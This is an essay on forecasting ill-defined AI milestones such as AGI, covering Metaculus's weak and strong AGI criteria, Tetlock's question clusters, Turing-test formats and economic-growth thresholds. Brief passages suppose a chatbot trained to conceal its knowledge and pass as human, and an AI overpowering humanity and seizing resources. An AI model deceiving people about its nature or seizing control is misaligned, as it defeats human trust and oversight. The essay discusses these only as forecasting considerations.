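# Forecasting AGI and other ill-defined AI milestones with several differently defined questions

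## Why one definition of AGI is not enough for a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Some people use the term for a program that could pass any written exam, while others mean a machine that could take over nearly every job, including manual ones. Transformative AI is also loosely defined, as AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and people can disagree about what is comparable. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's definition, and two people who disagree only about the definition can give dates twenty years apart.

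Forecasting projects operationalize the vague concept of AGI by replacing it with a concrete, checkable test, then ask when an AI system will pass that test. Many tests are possible, and they can lead to quite different dates, so some projects ask more than one question about nominally the same milestone.

### How a forecasting platform settles a question

Metaculus, an online platform started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, is one of the main sites for these questions. Its users state probabilities rather than bet money, and the site scores their forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a user enters one number. On a question about when something will happen, the user spreads probability over a range of dates, including, if the question allows it, the time after the last date on the scale. Metaculus combines these entries into a community prediction, a median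 that gives recent forecasts more weight. For a date question, people usually quote the median date. A median of 2035 means that the combined forecast puts half its probability before 2035 and half after, so there can still be a lot of uncertainty about the year.

Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written rules for how and when Metaculus will settle it. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. The background text on the question page is there to help forecasters and normally doesn't affect the outcome. A headline date "for AGI" is therefore a date for whatever the criteria describe. If two careful people interpret the criteria in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the community prediction will mix answers to two different questions.

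Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports of a supposed success conflict. It declares a question "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them. For example, a question might require a score of 90% on a test whose owners later change the marking, so that 90% no longer means what it did. Until April 2023 Metaculus used "ambiguous" for both. In either case nobody gets a score, and years of forecasts can go unchecked. Metaculus also warns that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future, because the author has to anticipate more ways the world could change.

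### The rigor-relevance trade-off

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check for vagueness called the Clairvoyance Test, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened, without asking what the question's author meant. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. The question is interesting, but people would argue about what a goal is and how to tell where it came from.

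Tetlock had run into this problem with the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described it as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve clearly within a set time. Relevant questions bear on what policymakers worry about, such as the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament can't score them as they stand. It could ask about Spanish bond yields instead, though someone who cares about the eurozone may reasonably not care about the answer. Tetlock said critics compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

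The question "Will a model score above 80% on this benchmark by December?" is easy to resolve, but few people outside the field will care about the answer. Nearly everyone cares about "When will AI transform the economy?", but nobody could score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the questions most relevant to policy may also take decades to resolve, by which time the answer may be useless. They want a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset each other, including some that resolve cleanly but have an uncertain link to the big issue and some that are plainly about the big issue but hard to resolve.

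### How operationalizations fail

Precise questions have their own problems. The most useful list of them is in *Best practices for question writing* by the company Parallel, which gives short examples, mostly about AI. Parallel's founders, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, worked with Metaculus users on a dictionary of standard definitions for AI forecasting questions.

Ambiguity is the plainest failure: the question contains a term with several meanings. "AGI" is Parallel's own example, along with "hardcoded knowledge".

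A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover an outcome that could well occur. Suppose a question resolves positively if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article then finds that the software is better in a few domains and worse in most, it is unclear how the question should resolve, even though every word of it was clear.

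In a spurious resolution, an event meets the criteria as written but has nothing to do with what the question's author wanted to know. Parallel gives the hypothetical example of the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" when the US government takes over Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing. Ford has a research division for self-driving cars, so the answer is arguably yes.

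A trivial pathway is harder to spot because the criteria may be sound even though the outcome depends on something unrelated to the subject. Parallel's example asks when an AI system without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. There was a yearly competition, but interest in it was low and performance had declined in some years. A good forecaster would therefore spend little time on what makes the game difficult for a machine and would mostly consider whether anyone with money and skill would try. A late date on such a question is not evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

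Finally, question writers can choose a bad threshold. A question about when machines could do 100% of jobs may get a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations, such as Parallel's example of underwater basket weaving, could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. A threshold can also be so extreme that the answer is obvious, as with whether yearly global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion.

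Preventing one of these failures can make others more likely, which is part of why even a careful author can't write a perfect AGI question. An author who fears a spurious resolution adds conditions, but each one can go out of date. A test with many conditions is also expensive to stage, so the forecast starts to depend on whether somebody will pay for the test.

### What a forecaster can do about a vague term

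The easiest way to ask about AGI is to leave the term vague. If a survey simply asks when AGI will arrive, respondents can answer about the thing they care about, including any parts of the concept that a formal test would leave out. But nobody can score the answers, or tell whether a shift in the average date reflects news about AI or a change in what people mean by AGI.

Another option is to use one careful definition. Parallel's *Open Problems* quotes a sample definition of "high-level machine intelligence" from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization: a computer system that can outperform the median-skilled employee in 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. A judge could in principle check that, and forecasters would know what they were forecasting. But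 a machine that outperformed a worker on $50,000 a year could cost $500 million a year and still meet the definition, and no employer would buy it at that price. A forecast for this milestone could therefore be accurate and still mislead a reader who wanted to know when jobs would disappear.

It is also not obvious which careful definition to choose. Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* also contains a test called human-machine intelligence parity, which Aguirre had proposed for a Metaculus question. Expert interviewers spend two hours asking a machine and three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science the same exam questions, and the machine has to outscore at least two of the students. A system could pass this test without being able to do an electrician's work. The dictionary has no entry for AGI itself, though its entry on a competing idea refers to AGI "as defined above".

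A project can also let a panel decide how a question resolves. For questions that Metaculus thinks could be among its most important 1%, it names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to settle the question. Tetlock described a looser version, which he credited to Drazen Prelec of MIT. In his example, forecasters predict whether a panel of Russia experts will judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia has become more aggressive than it was in 2015, so nobody has to define aggression. With AGI, a panel with enough discretion could reject a spurious success, or rule that a laboratory could plainly build a system that nobody has bothered to build. But forecasters then have to predict the judges as well as the technology, and judges' standards may drift as AI becomes familiar. Agreement among judges also doesn't prove that they are right. Karger and colleagues favor a related method,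 in which teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's judgments, but they concede that teams may converge because they share a misconception.

The remaining response is to ask several questions, which is what Metaculus recommends when a question fails the Clairvoyance Test. Someone who wants to know whether the United States will decline as a world power could ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether federal debt held by the public will exceed 200% of GDP. A set of separately settled questions that bear on one vague concept is called a question cluster. If one question fails, the others are still usable, and a reader can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of test. But the reader no longer gets a single answer, and anyone with an agenda can quote whichever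 date suits them. A cluster also doesn't fix a flaw that all its questions share.

### Tetlock's question clusters

The deliberate use of question clusters comes from Tetlock's attempt to escape the rigor-relevance trade-off. In 2015 he proposed taking a big question that no forecasting tournament could score and asking several small, related questions that a tournament could score. To learn whether China will become more aggressive, for example, forecasters would estimate the chance of a clash with Japan around disputed islands, an attempt to block US naval forces in part of the western Pacific, a rise in Chinese defense spending, and so on. Each answer would contribute a little to the larger debate. Tetlock looked for similar questions about AI, and Muehlhauser passed on his request in *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*.

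Tetlock explained the link between small and big questions in terms of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an indicator is under two rival views. Suppose an indicator has a 60% chance of occurring if AI progress over the next decade will be fast and a 20% chance if it will be slow. Someone who began at even odds should move to three to one in favor of fast progress if the indicator occurs, and to two to one against if it doesn't. A second indicator should move the odds again only to the extent that it adds new information. If both indicators depend on the same product launch, it is a mistake to count them separately. Karger and colleagues therefore asked experts for indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. The outcome they considered was a "4th Industrial Revolution", in which rapid advances in AI cause major dislocation in white-collar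 work by about 2040.

The political scientist Margaret Levi, who attended Tetlock's talk, wasn't persuaded. She said China might do several of the things on the list for local reasons, and together they might not mean the country had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed, and replied that the indicators shift a debate one way or the other but don't decide it. Some descriptions of clusters suggest a much stronger claim. In Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*, Warren Hatch, chief executive of the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc, writes that aggregating the separate probabilities generates "a comprehensive forecast" of the strategic question. That works only if someone already knows how each small question bears on the large one. A tournament doesn't test that knowledge, because it scores only the forecasts on small questions,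 such as those about bond yields or naval clashes. The link to the large question still rests on expert hunches.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose conditional trees to narrow it. A tree makes forecasters state how their view of a later outcome X would change if an earlier event A did or did not happen. A good branching event moves the average forecast a lot and leaves forecasters in closer agreement, so the authors score it with an evidence ratio:

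Evidence ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two cases)

The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and ε is a small constant. In the paper's made-up example, the chance that world economic growth exceeds 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI has become strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it hasn't. With a spread of ten percentage points in each case, the ratio would be about 3.5. If the branching event is instead a Red Sox win in the World Series, the chance of such growth is 15% either way and the ratio is zero. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, later tried the approach on the debate about AI risk, with 75 questions drawn from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three highly skilled generalist forecasters. The ratio still measures what forecasters believe about the link, so a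 group that agreed on a wrong view of it would get a high ratio.

### Rival definitions and proxies

Tetlock's clusters are proxy clusters, whose questions measure causes, signs or parts of a larger matter. A naval clash, for example, is not the same thing as Chinese aggression. AGI questions are often grouped differently. One option Parallel lists for handling the word "AGI" is to number its meanings, as AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and AGI.d3, and let people forecast each. This creates an alternative-definition cluster, whose questions are competing tests for the same milestone. Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions are one such pair.

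Forecasters can give a median of 2030 for one definition of AGI and 2040 for another without contradicting themselves. The ten-year gap shows how much the forecast depends on the definition. When one test includes every requirement of an easier test, we can also check the forecasts for consistency, because the harder test can't be passed before the easier one. Proxies seldom allow such a check. One economic indicator may rise while another stays flat, so forecasts of a rise in one and no change in the other may both be right.

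Resolution also means something different for rival tests than for proxies. When a system passes one of several rival tests, AGI has arrived according to that test, and people then argue about whether the test was any good. After a proxy resolves, forecasters have to estimate how much the result changes the probability of the larger outcome. To combine several questions into one number, they also have to give each question a weight.

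The same question can be a definition for one person and only a sign for another. A question about a conversation test is a definition for someone who thinks AGI is the ability to pass for human in conversation. For someone worried about mass unemployment, it is at most a sign, and perhaps a poor one.

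## Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions

Metaculus opened its two best-known AGI questions in 2020. The weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January, and the strong AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. The details of these tests matter because people often quote the two median forecasts as dates for AGI.

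### What a system has to do

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of the weak criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the strong question on a prediction site where users bet play money, reproduces an early wording of the strong criteria.

| | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question |
| --- | --- | --- |
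| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 90% on average across a large question-and-answer dataset, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile among students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only one answer per problem |
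| Game or physical task | Learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent |

The weak tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The strong question only requires that some humans could complete each test.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for instance, "it" must refer to the trophy. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. The SAT is a US college admission exam, and a score of 600 in mathematics was at the 75th percentile in 2016.

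The strong question's knowledge dataset, created by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects. APPS is a collection of programming problems, and under its strict scoring a program earns credit only if it passes every check for its problem. For the model car, the system has to work from human-readable instructions and control suitable robotic hardware by itself. In the adversarial Turing test, the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants and to identify the machine.

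Both questions also require "a single unified software system", so a developer can't connect a chatbot to a separate game-playing program and enter the pair. The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or to name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement helps prevent a spurious resolution, but it has become harder to apply as AI agents have learned to write and run their own programs. If a language model trains a small neural network to play Montezuma's Revenge and then uses it to play the game, judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is one system or two.

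### Who decides, and which question resolves first

Either question can resolve without anyone running all of these tests. The weak question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The strong question can resolve on the same two kinds of evidence, but the three-person vote can also resolve it on its own, even if nobody has run the tests. Metaculus's administrators judge whether a given Turing test was well designed.

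Accepting developers' claims makes the questions less dependent on somebody paying for a Turing test or a robot. It also gives weight to companies that profit from those claims, although the word "credible" allows unsupported ones to be rejected.

The rule about dates is less clear. Each question resolves to the first date on which a publicly available report describes the system "and its capabilities", even if the judges accept the system later. If a company releases a model in March and someone shows in December that it can learn Montezuma's Revenge, the rule could reasonably mean either month.

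The criteria allow the strong question to resolve before the weak one, so a forecaster can put some probability on that order without making a logical mistake. A system that survived two hours of hostile questioning with images and audio would almost certainly do well in a Loebner-style contest, but the strong question doesn't require Atari games, Winograd schemas or the SAT. A company could pass all four strong tests with a system it had never tried on Montezuma's Revenge, and Metaculus could then resolve the strong question while the weak one stayed open. The weak question probably wouldn't stay open for long, because the company could run the game.

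### How the forecasts have moved

According to The Decoder, the median for the weak question was 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had entered forecasts. It was October 2042 about a year before the outlet's report, and by July 2023 it had fallen to January 2026, with 747 forecasters. The table below gives both medians from October 2022 on.

| When | Weak median | Strong median | Difference |
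| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | about 2028 | about 2040 | about 12 years |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 years |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August–September 2032 | about 4.4 years |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| By 26 July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

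After mid-2023, the median date for Metaculus's weak AGI question mostly moved later, even though AI was improving quickly. The median was 11 December 2026 in December 2024, 2 May 2027 in July 2025, and 17 October 2027 in late October 2025. Over three years, the expected date had moved back by more than two years, probably because forecasters saw AI improve but saw nobody complete the awkward parts of the criteria.

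Both Metaculus medians then fell between 20 June and 26 July 2026. The weak question's median went from 23 June 2028 to 3 September 2027, and the strong question's went from February 2033 to 8 November 2030, a shift of more than two years. The weak question gained 65 comments in that time, more than in the previous eight months, so evidently many users were looking at it again. Both questions were still open on 26 July.

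Forecasters still disagreed a lot about these dates. In July, the middle half of the weak forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029, and that of the strong forecast from March 2028 to October 2036. The two ranges overlap by more than a year and a half.

### What the narrowing gap can mean

Since October 2022, the gap between the medians has shrunk from about 12 years to about three, almost entirely because the strong question's median moved nine or ten years earlier. The weak question's median ended up close to where it began. The simplest reading is that forecasters now expect robotics and the other harder tests to follow language ability much sooner than they used to.

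But the gap didn't close steadily between October 2022 and July 2026. It was already down to about 3.3 years in the winter of 2024–25, then widened to 5.6 by October 2025 because the strong median moved three years later and the weak one less than a year. The gap can also narrow for reasons that have little to do with robots. If the Atari game delays the weak question's resolution, the weak median moves later and the gap shrinks, even if forecasters haven't changed their minds about the strong tests.

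The difference between two medians is also not a forecast of the time between two events. Suppose three futures are equally likely. The weak question resolves in 2026 and the strong one in 2036 in the first, in 2027 and 2028 in the second, and in 2030 and 2031 in the third. The medians are 2027 and 2031, four years apart, yet the wait is one year in two of the three futures. The two questions also have overlapping but not identical groups of forecasters, some of whom may have updated one forecast and forgotten the other. Metaculus has separate questions about time lags.

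### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the title?

The most damaging criticism of both questions is that forecasters may not be predicting when an AI will pass the tests. Someone who sees "general AI system" in a title can enter a date for AGI as they imagine it, without considering requirements such as the strong question's model car assembly.

The weak question's earlier title may have encouraged this. That title, which is still in the question's web address on Metaculus, asked about the first "artificial general intelligence system". The present title, with "weakly general AI", describes a lesser milestone and fits the tests better. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored a copy of the strong question's page in March 2026. Among the factors users gave there to explain their forecasts, a war over Taiwan and strong US regulation of AI companies had the most votes. Either event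 would affect almost any AI milestone, so the votes don't show how carefully users read the question.

There is also some evidence that people read the criteria. In Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. The slow drift of the weak median after 2023 fits this too, since forecasters going by the title alone would more likely have moved their dates earlier as chatbots improved. Metaculus also scores people on the criteria, which gives them a reason to read them, at least if they expect the question to resolve while they still care about their score. The sudden drop in both medians in summer 2026 is harder to interpret, because it could reflect news relevant to the tests or a general feeling that AI was moving faster.

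Even if every forecaster follows the criteria, the tests may not capture what readers mean by AGI. The tests are all short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to run a project for several weeks, which is a large part of many office jobs. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market's creator worries that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities could satisfy the strong criteria. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but there were only seven of them, and the creator's personal judgment decides the outcome. Conversely, a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail the strong question, however much it changed the economy.

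The questions can be defended because Metaculus never offered them as complete definitions of AGI. Each one has four tests, varied enough that a narrow program is unlikely to pass them all, and people can check the results. Requiring a physical task is also reasonable if AGI means matching people at everything they do, including manual work.

### The Turing tests

The weak question borrows its conversation test from the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023, reconstructs the rules from the 2018 contest. Four judges each held four 25-minute conversations, questioning one bot and one human by instant message in each. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges. The post argues that this was the hardest of the four weak criteria because it was the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can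 keep pressing on it. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the weak criteria by July 2024, an outcome the post described as hard to imagine. The question was still open two years after that date.

A machine can also reveal itself by performing too well. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person who knew the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human. Companies also train chatbots to decline certain requests, so a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize a chatbot by the way it refuses. On this view, a commercial chatbot could keep failing Turing tests no matter how capable it became.

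This objection is weaker than it looks. Most people would also decline to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so it is the way the machine refuses that identifies it, and a developer could train a version that reacts more like a puzzled stranger. But companies have little commercial reason to make a product that hides its knowledge and pretends to be a person, and being able to make one easily does not satisfy the criteria.

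Metaculus has had trouble with the Loebner Prize before. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the last contest, so there was no medal to award. It attracted five forecasters and resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The weak AGI question is easier to resolve because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, which anyone can organize. But the organizer has to decide which features of the old contest matter, and the last contest, in 2019, didn't use judges. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and closed with a 60% community prediction, but was still unresolved in December 2024.

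The best-known recent result comes from a much easier format. Participants in a Turing test mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. A commenter on Manifold noted that the test lasted only five minutes. The result is good evidence that a language model can sound human, but Loebner judges had 25 minutes, and the strong question allows two hours.

### Montezuma's Revenge

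By early 2026, the Atari game looked to some observers like the last obstacle to the weak question. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued this in February, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). In the tally it reports, GPT-4.5 gets credit for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, but the criteria require a single model. Newer models generally do better than older ones on written tests, so one newer model could probably pass both the Winograd schemas and the SAT. The Turing test is more doubtful because of the five-minute format.

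The game may reveal little about general intelligence. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colors. The same source considers the weak question to have "resolved in spirit" in 2020, when GPT-3 showed broad language ability and a program called Agent57 showed broad ability at Atari games. But those were two separate programs, which is what the unified clause exists to exclude. The game is the only weak test in which a system has to learn something from experience within a fixed budget, and without it a model could qualify on text and images alone.

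It is also unclear how many people are working on Montezuma's Revenge. In early 2021, forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) predicted the best score that a program without special knowledge of the game would have reached by February 2023. Their median was about 1.08 million points, and the answer was 43,791, at the very bottom of the question's scale. Only 35 people took part, but a miss of that size suggests that researchers had turned to other problems. A forecaster on the weak question therefore has to guess whether anyone will return to the game.

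Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of play, rather than the weak question's 100 hours. In November 2025, its median was April 2026, 18 months before the weak question's median at the time. This is weak evidence that the game wasn't the real obstacle to resolving the weak question, because the Montezuma's Revenge question had just 62 forecasters, some of whom may not have looked at it for years.

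### Changes to the criteria

Metaculus has changed the wording of both questions since they opened. Early copies of the weak question allow "less than ten SAT exams" in the system's training data but don't limit other mathematics problems. This was meant to ensure that a system solved the problems instead of remembering them. But developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes far more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a list of what it contains. A strict reading of the clause could have disqualified every leading model, even though all of them can pass the test easily. The criteria no longer included the clause in 2026.

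The strong question has become easier too. It used to require at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge dataset as well as the 90% average. By 26 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, only the average remained. A system that does badly in one subject can now pass if it does well enough in the others. One argument for the change is that a few wrong entries in a small subject's answer key could have kept the question from resolving. But the old minimum tested breadth, which is central to a question about general AI.

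Edits like these keep a question usable over many years, and forecasters can update their answers when the wording changes. But a 2023 median and a 2026 median are answers to slightly different questions, so some of the movement between them could come from the edits rather than from news about AI.

### Where the questions stand

Current models easily pass the weak question's written tests and have averaged above 90% on the strong question's knowledge dataset. The APPS criterion is probably within reach, but developers now prefer to report results on harder programming tests, so a system might meet it without anyone publishing the score. Nobody appears to have formally run a Loebner-style contest or a two-hour adversarial Turing test with a current model, or had one assemble the Ferrari model car.

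When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition. His remark doesn't satisfy either question's rule about developers' statements, which requires developers to vouch that the system meets the listed criteria. OpenAI could settle the weak question by stating credibly that GPT-6 Astra can learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours and pass the other three tests. For the strong question, it would also have to vouch that the system can assemble the model car.

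## Other definitions put to Metaculus users and expert panels

The weak and strong AGI questions are both about what a single system can do. Metaculus users also forecast a harder conversation test, jumps in world economic output, and the time between milestones, so we can check whether the dates for different definitions are consistent. Two expert panels allow a cleaner comparison because in each panel the same people answered questions about several definitions.

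### A harder Turing test

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has written several of Metaculus's AI questions, wrote *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) to define AGI more clearly than one of his earlier questions had. Its only test is conversation. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means much the same as in the strong AGI question, except that the human participants must also try to show that they are human.

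The pass mark is more lenient than those conditions suggest. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans in the test, the machine passes if at least half the judges name one of the humans as the most likely impostor. A judge guessing at random would name the machine one time in six, so the machine could pass even if judges identified it three times as often as they would by chance.

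In October 2025 the median forecast from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. An older question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, covers a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass that test in time.

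The forecasting group Samotsvety based its definition of AGI on Barnett's work. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), AGI arrives when someone develops a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts, even if nobody runs the test. The group gave this a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It also told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" so that they could ignore annoying edge cases. That probably brought the forecasts closer to what the group cared about, but each forecaster then had to decide which failures were edge cases.

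Judges could still detect a very capable machine, as in a Loebner-style contest. *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023), by one of the group's members, extends this objection beyond chatbots, pointing to hidden watermarks and badly drawn hands in AI images. (The title refers to the procedure for detecting androids in the film *Blade Runner*.) An expert judge needs only one such sign to identify a machine, so AI could transform the economy years before it passes Barnett's test. A machine could also pass the test and change very little, because it costs more than the workers it would replace or because regulators keep it out of most jobs.

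### Economic thresholds

Other questions are about economic growth rather than how an AI system behaves. The usual reasoning comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who wrote a widely read report on AI timelines, and the Metaculus user nostramus quotes it in the background to a question on growth after AGI. Cotra draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 20–30%, enough to more than double the economy in four years.

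Cotra's definition covers software that would cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. GDP measures only growth that has happened, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense could exist for years before a GDP question resolved.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037 in July 2025, and forecasters gave an 11% probability to a date after 2100. By February 2026 the median had moved to May 2040, according to Longterm Wiki, which summarizes the milestone as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. On a separate Metaculus question about when the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, the median moved from October 2050 to October 2059 over the same seven months.

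Comparing output with its highest previous level keeps the question from resolving because of a recovery. If a war cut world output by 20%, growth of 25% would only return it to its earlier level. But GDP could also fail to reflect a transformation. If AI overpowered humanity and took the world's resources for its own ends, measured GDP might collapse. Barnett therefore wrote another Metaculus question, about when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every prior year.

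Even with a clear threshold, the forecast depends a lot on who answers. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that no year before 2043 will see the same 30% jump in world output. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus's *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 85% chance, which implies a 15% chance of the jump. In July 2025, traders in a small Manifold market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, put the chance of the jump at 45%. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's date question gave a 25% chance that it would come by December 2035, seven years before Caplan's deadline.

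Some people have bet money on a lower threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. It's risky to read that figure as the bettors' probability, since they may value money differently if everyone's income has just jumped.

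### Do the dates fit together?

Metaculus also asks how long the waits between milestones will be, so we can add a predicted wait to a predicted date and compare the result with another forecast. The table shows the forecasts used in two such checks.

| Forecast | Median | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AGI | April 2028 | March 2026 |
| Wait from weak AGI to superintelligence | 34.5 months | March 2026 |
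| Strong AGI | August 2032 | March 2026 |
| Strong AGI | April 2033 | February 2026 |
| Wait from AGI to world GDP 25% above any earlier year | 4.07 years | February 2026 |
| World GDP 30% above any earlier year | October 2059 | February 2026 |

The superintelligence question, by the Metaculus user casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, counts from the arrival of weak AGI, as the weak AGI question defines it. It defines superintelligence as AI that can do any task people could do in 2021, including brain surgery and professional football, at least as well as the best of them. The AI may design other systems to do the work, and it has seven days to acquire a skill it lacks. Adding the forecast of 34.5 months to the weak AGI forecast of April 2028 gives early 2031, about a year and a half before the strong AGI median. This order is odd, because an AI that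 met the superintelligence standard could surely also assemble the model car that the strong AGI question requires.

The economic check looks worse. Adding 4.07 years to the strong AGI forecast of April 2033 puts a 25% jump in spring 2037, yet forecasters didn't expect a 30% jump until 2059. The background to the 25% question loosely describes AGI as the ability to understand or learn intellectual tasks at a human level, but this loose definition doesn't explain the gap. If forecasters had weak AGI in mind, the 25% jump would come around 2032, making the gap even wider. The difference between 25% and 30% might explain some of the gap, since growth could peak in between, but five percentage points seems too small a difference to explain all 22 years.

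A better explanation is that adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2033 or 2060, and the economic jump is equally likely to follow one, four or 40 years later. The medians are 2033 and four years, which add up to 2037. But the jump comes by 2037 in only four of the nine equally likely combinations, and its median date is 2061. When both forecasts have a long tail of late outcomes, adding the medians tends to give a date that is too early.

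The actual forecasts have such tails. In February 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the 25% wait ran from −1.24 years (the jump comes before AGI) to 16.4 years. A modest tail would remove the year-and-a-half discrepancy in the superintelligence check, so I would not call that one a contradiction.

The economic gap is harder to remove this way. Someone who gives a 75% chance to AGI by a certain date, and a 75% chance to the jump following within 16.4 years, must give at least a 50% chance to both happening. In July 2026 forecasters gave strong AGI a 75% chance by October 2036. Adding February's figure of 16.4 years for the wait puts the median for a 25% jump no later than early 2053. The limit in February would have been somewhat later, because the strong AGI forecast moved earlier between February and July. This arithmetic could explain much of the gap, but only if the late outcomes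 combine in nearly the most extreme way possible.

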